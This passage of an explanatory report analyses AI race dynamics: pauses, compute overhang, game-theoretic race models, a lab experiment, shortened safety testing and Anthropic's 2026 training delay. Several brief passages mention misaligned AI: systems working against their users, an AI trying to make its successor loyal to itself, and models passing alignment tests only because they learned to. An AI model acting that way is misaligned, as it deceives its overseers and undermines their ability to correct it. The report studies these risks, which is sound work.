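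Kokotajlo is more hopeful about what extra time could achieve, but not about the chances of getting it. He told 80,000 Hours that a decade would probably be too short for humans to solve the problem alone. But if they first produced trustworthy AI researchers at about human level, he found it plausible that a billion of these, working at a hundred times human speed, could solve it in a few years. Most of the benefit therefore depends on getting the first AI researchers to be honest. If that fails, the extra years of AI research could be worthless or even harmful, because the systems producing it may be working against their users.

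A developer can therefore learn more from its results than from how much time it has. If its safety methods keep working on systems they were not developed on, more time is probably helping. But if each new model needs new improvised fixes, another six months may add little to *S*.

### When the danger comes from having the systems

More time can also increase risk if most of the danger comes from systems that already exist. Gan proves this for a simple case in which the danger per month is the same at every level of capability, advancing adds no further danger, and safety knowledge grows at the same rate however fast the developer goes. Slowing down then doesn't make any month safer, and it adds more months of danger at the end.

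Danger probably does rise with capability, so this case is unrealistic for a whole takeoff period, but it reasonably describes a pause that starts too late. With Gan's numbers and no help from AI, a pause that begins after about month 16 of the 18-month takeoff raises the total risk, however long it lasts. The developer would do better to finish quickly, but only because the model includes no danger after the takeoff period ends. This amounts to assuming that a top-level AI still under human control can keep its successors safe. If that is wrong, rushing through the last two months would only make the next danger arrive sooner.

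A company can avoid much of this problem by withdrawing its system from use as well as halting research. The AI Futures Project argues that if a company catches its AI trying to make the next model loyal to that AI, the company should shut the AI down until it has good safeguards, because slowing down would not be enough. A company that fully withdraws a system loses the revenue from it and its help with safety research, so companies will be tempted to keep the system running during what they call a pause.

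The same problem affects legal limits on monthly risk. In the project's example, three companies are each allowed an average risk of about 1% a month, and the total risk after 17 months is 40%. If the rules stretched the takeoff period from 18 months to 30, the same limit would allow a total of about 60%. To keep the total at 40% over 30 months, the government would have to limit each company to an average of about 0.6% a month. The government needs to tighten the monthly limit as development slows, or cap the total as well.

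### When unused computing power allows a sudden jump

Gan's 40% figure assumes that computing power stays constant during the year-long pause, but a pause in AI research does not stop factories from making chips. In the rest of the model, computing power doubles every six months. If it kept doubling during the pause, the developer would restart with four times as much. This would double the speed of research and shorten the takeoff period from 18 months to about 11. The pause would then delay the end of that period by only five months, and the risk would be 52%.

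The developer could avoid this by restarting more slowly. If it gave capability research an eighth of its computing power instead of half, research would proceed at the original speed and the risk would fall back to 40%. It could also use some of the freed chips for safety work. But the developer may be unwilling to restart slowly after its rivals have spent a year catching up.

Longer pauses are much more dangerous if they collapse, because the computing power that accumulates during them would speed up a runaway takeoff. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares this accumulation to a city filling its streets with firewood after stopping a fire at its gates. In *AI 2040*, rivals agree to halt improvements in AI software around 2030 while computing power keeps growing, about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times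 as much computing power makes a runaway takeoff about five times as fast. At that rate, a takeoff that would have lasted a year in 2030 would last about two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

Software can accumulate in the same way. Under the plan, researchers publish new methods and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the agreement could start using all the forbidden methods at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to attempt a takeoff, so more of them would have to comply. In response, the AI Futures Project proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's new data centres if the agreement fails.

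How much the chance of a pause collapsing matters depends on how dangerous it is to race now. Suppose that racing now carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, a pause that lasts until the safety work is finished carries 25%, and a pause that collapses carries 95%. Pausing then reduces the overall risk if the chance of collapse is below about 71%. If racing instead carries a 10% risk, a completed pause 5% and a collapsed pause 60%, the chance of collapse must be below about 9%. Forethought makes the more general point that someone who is nearly certain a race would end in extinction has little to lose from a faster one, but someone who expects AI to develop slowly anyway could, by pausing, create the explosion they were trying to prevent.

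## Why do close races lead developers to take more risk?

Developers in a close race take more risk because a little extra speed can decide who wins, while much of the harm from an accident would fall on others. Most of the support for this claim comes from mathematical models, and the rest comes from one laboratory experiment and a few reports about how AI companies test their systems. In the models, hostility between rivals and a large prize for the winner generally make a race more dangerous. Results differ on whether rivals are more careful when they can see how far ahead the others are.

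### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing one.

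A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The team doesn't care who wins if enmity is 0, but it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, its score would be 0.1. The follower could beat it with any safety level just below 0.4, which would give it almost a 40% chance of success instead of none. The leader would have to lower its safety level in response, and the follower would undercut it again. This ends when the leader's safety level reaches 0.2, because the follower could then draw level only by taking no precautions, which would make a disaster certain if it won. The leader wins the race, with an 80% chance of disaster.

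If enmity were 0.5, the leader could choose 0.4. The follower could still win with a safety level just under 0.2, but this would be worth slightly less than 0.2 to it, and letting the leader win would be worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. In general,

leader's safety level = lead in capability ÷ enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.5, a leader that is 0.5 ahead can be completely safe, while one that is only 0.05 ahead has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

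Teams may also know only their own capability, or not even that. If two teams know nothing, each expects to win half the time. With *µ* and enmity both at 1, a team that lowers its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 1 percentage point, and the value of each extra win equals its safety level. It also raises its AI's chance of failing by 1 percentage point in the half of races it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of 0.5.

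The table shows the chance of disaster in four races, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have. The percentages come from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
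| Five teams, enmity 1, *µ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

A higher *µ* means skill matters more. Teams then differ more in capability, but dropping all precautions still gains a team only one point, so cutting corners is less likely to change who wins. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because a team with a small chance of winning has less to lose by being careless. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With enmity at 0.5 and *µ* at 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

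The model describes a single contest in which nobody can reward or punish a rival later. Firms that watch each other over time can sometimes keep to a slower pace, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds for two firms.

### What rivals know about one another

In this model, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. If teams know their own capabilities, keeping them secret may be safer than sharing them when enmity is high and skill matters. The danger in a secret race comes from a weak winner, and a weak team wins only if all the teams are weak. This is less common than a close second, which is the source of danger when capabilities are public.

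In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, a higher score only raises the chance of winning, and a number called decisiveness sets by how much. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, 77% if it is 6 and 98% if it is 20. States usually take more risk in a more decisive race because they gain more from each precaution they skip.

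Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when the race is very decisive, which in their main example means a decisiveness above about 6. States that learn they are close cut their precautions, but states that learn they are far apart compete less, and below that level the second effect is larger. The earlier result covers the extreme case, in which the slightest lead guarantees victory.

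It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expected a race to be more decisive when a new technology builds on an existing one, since states can then predict what their efforts will achieve. This may well be true of companies that train ever larger versions of similar models. Openness helps least when rivals are close, as OpenAI and Anthropic were in July 2026.

Secrecy can also make a leader race as if it were behind. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, but it kept building and had over 1,000 by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this and their other historical cases to illustrate their model, so they are weak evidence that the model is right.

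One extension of the model probably fits AI better than the basic version does, because AI companies train and use powerful systems whether or not they end up winning. In this extension, both states test dangerous versions of the technology along the way, so each controls only part of the total risk and gains less by being careful. If enmity is 0.9, the states don't know their capabilities, and the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, each state chooses a safety level 45% lower than it would if only the winner's precautions mattered.

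A long lead may not make a race safer when the follower is very hostile. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of similar races between states, a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in that model, a larger gap makes the race more dangerous when hostility is high. This could be because a follower that can't accept losing has little reason to be careful if it can't win by working carefully.

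### When careful teams lose a repeated race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that lasts many rounds. In each round, a team can develop safely, which costs money and takes longer, or unsafely. An unsafe team may lose its winnings to a setback, which becomes more likely as the share of rounds it played unsafely rises. If others discover that a team is developing unsafely, it earns nothing that round. Some teams are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Over time, teams imitate whichever strategy earns the most.

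When the final prize is large and close, speed matters most. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to a safe team and 150 to an unsafe one, which reaches it 1.5 times as fast. A team that is always unsafe has a 60% chance of a setback that leaves it with nothing. Two safe teams share the prize and get 50 each, while two unsafe teams expect 0.4 × 75 = 30 each. If only one team is unsafe, it expects 0.4 × 150 = 60 and the safe team gets nothing. Each team therefore does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, so both choose to be unsafe and expect 30 instead of the 50 they would get if both were safe.

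At this speed, two teams are better off both being safe when the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1 ÷ 1.5, or 33%. But safe play spreads through imitation only when the chance is above 1 − 1 ÷ (3 × 1.5), or 78%. Regulation helps when the chance is between 33% and 78%. Above 78%, teams play safe anyway. Below 33%, unsafe teams earn more on average even after their setbacks, so forcing them to be safe would leave them worse off. With more than two teams, regulation helps over a wider range, because a single unsafe team can beat all the safe ones.

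If the prize is distant, earnings along the way matter more, and teams tend to act safely without much regulation. Han and colleagues found that when setbacks are unlikely, teams can even be too careful. They would gain from taking more risks, and close monitoring makes them poorer.

However, this case against regulation counts only the teams' own earnings. In the model, a setback hurts the team that took the risk or, in an extension, the other racers as well, but never the public. A start-up with a fast-growing product may do well to accept a 30% chance of losing everything, but a 30% chance of an AI takeover would be a bad gamble for everyone else. The argument is reasonable for ordinary product failures but should carry little weight for catastrophes.

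### A laboratory race

Han later helped test a similar race on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. About 44% of the participants were from South Africa and 11% from Poland.

Each participant played a company competing with one other company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 tokens, and a tie split the prize. But anyone who won or tied could lose all their earnings. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum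 risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group.

These rules made a single Unsafe choice very tempting. In a nine-round race between two people who always chose Safe, each would earn 59 tokens. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that person would win by half a step and expect to earn about 99 tokens, even in the 90% group.

The researchers had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at a 90% maximum risk than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. They found no evidence for either prediction, and the 60% and 90% groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. They then added the 10% group, which chose Unsafe more often than the other groups by about a third of a standard deviation. One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the paper's regressions support the direction given here.

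The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a participant would choose Unsafe. The odds of that choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe, controlling for the level of risk and the participant's position in the race.

The effect of falling behind is less certain than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 34%. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded first-round choices. Among people who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. Being ahead or behind probably mattered more than whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, but less than what the rival had just done.

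All the findings about rivals and position come from analyses the researchers chose after seeing their predictions fail. People's positions also depended on their own earlier choices, so those who were ahead may simply have been people who liked playing Unsafe.

The experiment provides only limited evidence about companies. Its participants were individuals playing for small sums over about ten rounds, without the boards, regulators and customers that companies answer to. Their risks threatened nobody else. Every participant had a rival, so the results cannot show that people without one would have been more careful. The results do make it more plausible that one company's risk-taking leads another to follow, even when the second company would itself be harmed by the risks it takes, but they provide almost no evidence about how large that effect would be.

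### The prize and the shared danger

Gan's model of three competing labs, which uses the same hazard equation as Gan's work on pauses, separates two reasons to race. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A lab that finishes the takeoff period earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. A one-year lead over two evenly matched rivals raises its chance from 33% to 55%. But a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, so a lab that speeds up endangers its rivals as well as itself.

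When the labs race, each puts half of its computing power into capability research. They finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A shared rule, chosen to maximize the labs' combined value, would lower the share of computing power going to capability research to 0.06%, stretch the takeoff period to 69 months, and reduce the risk to 6%.

To explain the difference, Gan asks how much safer an extra month would have to make the world before a lab accepted the delay. Under the common rule, lowering the cumulative hazard by 0.0025 is enough to make up for the labs getting their money later. A racing lab demands a reduction of about 0.083, 33 times as much. Of this, 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize and 0.005 from the lab ignoring the two thirds of the danger that falls on its rivals.

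The table shows what happens when Gan removes each cause. The 37 months in the third row come from applying Gan's formula for arrival times to the research share.

| Why labs hurry | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prize, and danger to others | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Danger to others only | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| The prize only | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
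| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The contest's share of the risk depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction. If each lab must first count all the danger it creates, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then lowers it by another 27 points, or 39% of the total reduction.

The shares depend on which cause is removed first, because the causes multiply each other. Suppose a lab that counted all the danger would add 0.025 to the cumulative hazard to get ahead by a month. If it counts only a third of the danger, it will add three times as much, or 0.075. Each cause therefore has much less effect without the other. Neither order is the correct one. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction, but only 44% if racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%.

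The 18 months are an input from the AI Futures Project's example, and Gan adjusted the value of a head start until racing labs chose that speed. If a head start mattered half as much, the labs would take 29 months and the risk would be 49%. The 69 months also depend on this set-up, and on labs being willing to almost stop capability research for years. If the common rule could delay them by at most 12 months, the risk would still be 47%. The rule is also based only on the labs' own losses, so a government that cared about everyone else's losses too might prefer to go even slower.

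### More competitors, and full openness

In Gan's model, labs race harder when there are more of them, because each has more rivals to take the prize from and bears a smaller share of the danger. Going from two labs to four shortens the takeoff period from 28 months to about 15 and raises the risk from 53% to 81%. This comparison assumes that an extra lab adds no danger simply by existing. If it does, each lab may slow down as the number of labs grows, but total risk still rose in the cases Gan tried, which had up to five labs.

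In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached a similar conclusion by dividing a fixed pool of resources among firms. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed and less to safety. They found that above a critical number of firms, each firm races even though it expects building AGI to leave it worse off than if nobody built it.

Suppose the first AGI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm $100 billion, and otherwise earns its maker $30 billion. The winner's expected payoff is 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 100 = −$9 billion, and each loser's is −$30 billion. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if someone is going to build it, each firm would rather do so itself. Dziuda gave this explanation in an article by her university's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). It may help explain why some AI executives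 ask for regulation while spending billions on the race.

In this example, winning is $21 billion better than losing, and would still be if the catastrophe cost ten times as much. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the general point that when everyone suffers the same catastrophe whoever causes it, its size doesn't affect each player's decision about when to deploy. This holds only if a firm believes it cannot change the chance of catastrophe. Gan's labs know that their own speed adds to the danger, so they slow down somewhat when the danger is greater.

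Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race but does not always make it more dangerous. When an industry has only a few firms, they can use the extra resources for safety as well as speed. A government that limits computing power might therefore make such an industry less safe.

Full openness would remove both of Gan's reasons to race. If every lab published its capability findings at once, they would all work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also bring everyone's arrival forward by the same amount, so the lab would gain only a third of the time its work saved, just as it bears only a third of the danger. The labs would then choose the same slow pace as under the common rule.

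Armstrong and colleagues warned about a different kind of openness. In their model, teams learn how capable their rivals are but cannot use their rivals' discoveries, so a close follower can still gain by cutting corners. In Gan's model, labs share the discoveries themselves. In practice, a company could regain a lead by publishing late or keeping its best ideas private. Foreign rivals could also read the findings, including careless rivals that would otherwise have been months behind. Gan's model leaves out this drawback, which is serious for a leader that wants to protect its lead-time window.

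### Safe enough for the developer

Competition also affects when a company releases a system it knows to be imperfect. The dangerous valley is the range of risk that a developer would accept but society should not. The company in the earlier example, which could earn $10 billion from a release and lose at most $50 billion, would accept any chance of disaster below 20%.

Competition raises the level of risk a company will accept. Suppose the company would lose $15 billion of existing business if it waited and a competitor released first. Going ahead is now worth $25 billion to it, and it would accept a risk of up to 50%. It would therefore release a system with a 30% chance of disaster, which it would have held back if it had no competitor.

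*Safeguarding the Safeguards* says the same problem can arise before release, when a developer decides whether to start or continue training a system that might be dangerous even inside the company. It suggests that governments require licences, so that someone with less to gain makes the decision. Developers could also agree to share very large profits. If such an agreement took half of the $10 billion in the example without a rival, the company would accept a risk of at most 10%. Tighter security and limits on access to computing power would leave fewer developers able to make such a decision alone.

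Better safety methods may also lead labs to go faster. In Gan's model, if safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their old speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs respond by raising the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. The improvement is still worth having, but the extra speed removes about a quarter of the benefit.

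### Testing under commercial pressure

OpenAI is the clearest public case of shortened testing. In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (April 2025), the Financial Times reported that the company had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models. Testers previously had several months, and those working on GPT-4 had six. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, so the shorter time alone does not prove that the tests were worse. But some dangerous abilities take testers weeks to find, and automated tests may miss them.

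In the same month, OpenAI revised its safety policy to allow it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such adjustment publicly and to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The policy still resembles the conditional strategy in Han's model, in which a team starts safe and then copies its rival.

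The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quoted the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that AI companies had often not deployed safeguards on models they used internally. This failure is different from rushed testing and could have causes other than competition, such as cost or staff who find the safeguards inconvenient.

Companies have also taken steps to reduce risk. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding their work with outside evaluators, although many people doubted the evaluators' independence and the state of their science. Cotra (2026) noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that after a series of incidents with misaligned AI, both companies reported slowing down reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.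 The two companies were each other's closest competitors at the time, so a close race does not always stop companies from slowing down, at least after visible failures.

Cotra also warned that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a company's alignment tests because it learned to pass them during training. If so, a developer that gave testers six months instead of six days could still release a dangerous system, and its rivals would have had six months to catch up.

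## What does a delay by a single company achieve?

A company that slows down alone delays dangerous AI by much less than its own delay, because its other research and its rivals' research continue. Anthropic provided the clearest example on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced three measures in his second pacing essay.

- **A training delay.** Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.
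- **A waiting period.** After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable.
- **A release pause.** Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that block misuse.

CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a six-week delay to a public release, but in Amodei's essay the six weeks apply to training.

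Amodei wrote that before training a more powerful model, Anthropic wanted better alignment and security than it had in November. The extra weeks were mainly for protecting the model's weights and improving its alignment, and no incident prompted them. He said the company would wait longer if its progress by January was unsatisfactory. Anthropic paused releases because its filters were not yet good enough for more capable models. The 14-day wait is a trial of a law he would like, which would require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. The law is meant to prevent a runaway process in which each AI builds its successor without human involvement.

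Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from teams that train and run models. More than 100 others were following. These moves could matter more than the delay, since they may last for years.

### Why six weeks can shrink to three days

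The AI Futures Project used its mathematical model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate the effect of the training delay. Lifland reported that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the project thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The figure is so low because Anthropic delayed one training run and not its research. During the six weeks, its staff can still look for better training methods and improve existing models, and new chips continue to arrive. The run that starts in January can use all of this, so it should produce a better model than a November run would have. The company mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those weeks. Roughly,

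time lost = length of delay × (1 − research speed with the old model ÷ research speed with the new one).

If the new model would make research 7% faster (an illustrative figure), a 42-day delay would set research back by 42 × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.07) days, or a little under three days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the same delay would set it back by three weeks, so a training delay achieves more late in the takeoff period.

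Delaying training can also make the next model differ more from the last one tested. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) warned of an "algorithmic overhang", in which methods keep improving while training is delayed.

However, the two to three days measure only when dangerous capabilities arrive, not how well the company has prepared for them. Suppose Anthropic finishes a major security upgrade in December. The upgrade would protect a run that starts in January from its first day, whereas spies might already have copied part of a run that started in November. Waiting until January would therefore improve security even if it delayed dangerous capabilities by only three days.

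### Why a waiting period has more effect

A waiting period delays research more because it applies to every new frontier model. Researchers use each model to help build the next, so time lost on one generation also delays all the later ones. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait maintained throughout takeoff would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A 60- to 90-day wait would postpone the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

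By the same formula, if a new model doubles the speed of research, a team that works with the old one for another 14 days loses seven days. After four such models, it has lost four weeks. If each model is only 10% better for research than the last, the team loses little more than a day per wait. The AI Futures Project therefore expects limits on the models used for AI research to have the largest effect when takeoff is fast. It points out that people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself may accept such limits, because they would expect them to slow research only slightly.

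Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the project's model separately and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Their results support Lifland's arithmetic but do not independently confirm the model. They explained that the delays are not longer because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back.

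Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock concluded that his proposals would not gain that much time. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimated that limiting capability research to 15% of companies' computing power from January 2027 would gain about a year.

Lifland stressed that the estimates for the 60 to 90 day wait are medians of very wide ranges. They also rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's trial covers only models that advance the frontier (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so a series of small improvements might escape it. To prevent this, annawang proposes covering any version of a model that is substantially more capable than the last one to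 complete its wait. The wait would begin when the developer sends an auditor a digital fingerprint of the weights.

The modelled delays may also overstate what the world gains if Anthropic waits alone. OpenAI's best model was roughly level with Anthropic's in November, so OpenAI could reach the milestones first without waiting.

The wait is also useful only if testers find problems during it. In annawang's proposal, staff may use the new model only for safety testing until the waiting period ends. That period might start at 10 days and rise to 90, because problems involving groups of AI agents, long tasks or memory take longer to appear. Fourteen days is near the bottom of that range.

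The release pause probably slows research the least, because a company can keep using an unreleased model itself. It keeps new hacking abilities from criminals and prevents competitors from using the new model's outputs for distillation, but it also keeps a better tool from defenders. The AI Futures Project would prefer that the public get a model before its developer may use it for AI research, so that society has time to respond. Anthropic partly avoided giving itself a head start by also limiting its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing.

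### What happens when one lab in three slows down

Gan used the model of three competing labs to compare restraint by one lab with a rule for all three. At full speed, each lab puts 50% of its computing power into capability research and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. In the table, one lab commits to a lower share and its two rivals then choose the shares that suit them best.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three slow equally |
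|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each case, restraint by a single lab achieves less than a third of the reduction that the common rule would. In the first row, Gan's formula for arrival times implies that the rivals finish the takeoff period only about two months later than they otherwise would. The restrained lab's chance of winning the commercial prize falls from 33% to about 1%.

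Most of the improvement in the first row comes from the restrained lab itself. If its rivals had not responded, the risk would have fallen to about 61%, and their slowdown lowers it by another four points. They slow down because each now has about an even chance of winning, so an extra month's head start is worth a little less to them relative to what they would lose in a catastrophe.

Rivals may not respond to a small slowdown. In Gan's main scenario, they keep their speed when one lab slows very slightly, but they would speed up if the prize were smaller.

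Anthropic's measures would reduce the risk only slightly in this model. If one of the three labs finished takeoff a month late and the others carried on, the total risk would fall from 75% to about 74.3%. At that rate, the four weeks gained from a 14-day wait would reduce the risk by about two thirds of a percentage point, and the two or three days gained from the training delay would reduce it by less than a tenth of a point. These figures are rough and combine two uncertain models. They also assume that the lab spends the same share of its computing power on safety as before, so they leave out any benefit from moving 100 people to safety work.

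### Do unilateral promises last?

Anthropic had once promised to do more on its own. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed it to pause training more powerful models whenever it could not meet its safety requirements for them. The policy made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. Later versions also let Anthropic lower its own safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards.

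In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. The company argued that if careful developers paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also thought that one company could not reach the highest levels of security without government help. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. According to *TIME*, the company still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

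The change damaged Anthropic's standing with some people who had supported it. Nolan reported that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, and the organisers gave the February decision as one of their reasons. More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

The November measures are consistent with the narrower promise. Anthropic's newest model had just set a record on the Epoch index, so the company had at least a small lead to give up. Amodei mostly announced decisions that Anthropic had already made, called the 14-day wait an experiment, and hoped to formalise the measures over time. Such limited commitments are harder for Anthropic to break, but rivals and governments cannot count on the restraint continuing.

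Other leading developers also tie their safeguards to what their rivals do. OpenAI's April 2025 policy lets the company relax its requirements in response to a competitor's release, but still obliges it to keep its safeguards stronger than that competitor's. Google DeepMind set a broader condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, writing that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

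Such clauses make sense for a single company, because strict safeguards on its own model achieve less when an equally dangerous model is available without them. But the clauses also let the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. OpenAI's condition limits how far it can lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival, while Google DeepMind's clause, as worded, sets no such limit.

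Gan's model also gives a reason to doubt voluntary pledges to slow down. At the slow pace that would be best for all three labs together, each lab would gain by speeding up, so a pledge would not hold unless something enforced it.

### Practice, pressure and the risk of losing the lead

A delay by one company may still be worthwhile as practice. The AI Futures Project's members all favour trying moderate measures immediately so that institutions learn how to apply them. Lifland values the 14-day wait partly for this reason. Anthropic will have to decide which models the wait covers and what staff may do with them in the meantime, and lawmakers would have to decide the same things when drafting any law.

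Outsiders have so far been unable to verify the training delay. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought an employee would expose such a trick. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic has given the evaluation groups METR and SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture access similar to an employee's, so they may be able to settle the question.

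Amodei hopes that Anthropic's example will put pressure on other companies, partly through recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He wrote that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this, but he gave no figures. Mowshowitz liked the idea but worried that candidates might praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about its importance.

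Mowshowitz's more serious objection was that a company that races to the front to set an example also gives others a reason to race. Amodei accepts that a company can influence others from second place, though less strongly. His concession weakens the argument that a careful company must protect every week of its lead to remain influential.

The delay seems to have done Anthropic little harm with investors. Its shares rose by about 7% after the announcement. Less than two weeks earlier, its stock market debut had raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially after a weekend of rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. If delaying training does turn out to do little financial harm, though, other companies will find it harder to argue that they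 cannot afford it.

The main objection to acting alone is that it hands the lead to less careful developers. This is a weak objection to the training delay, because if the delay postpones Anthropic's dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, it also gives rivals only two or three days to catch up. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are so close. The delay to Anthropic's next product may be that substantial, but on Lifland's figures the delay to the company's research is not.

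The objection is stronger against a delay long enough to make a large difference to safety. In another comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley imagined an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic develops AI quickly and a 60% chance if a competitor does. With those numbers, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely, but a limited delay could still be worthwhile. If the delay raised the chance of success under Anthropic's lead to 85%, it would be worthwhile as long as the chance of losing the lead because of it was below 20%, since 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 60% = 80%. If the chance of success under a competitor were 75% instead of 60%, that limit would rise to 50%.

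## When can rivals agree to slow down, and how long would an agreement hold?

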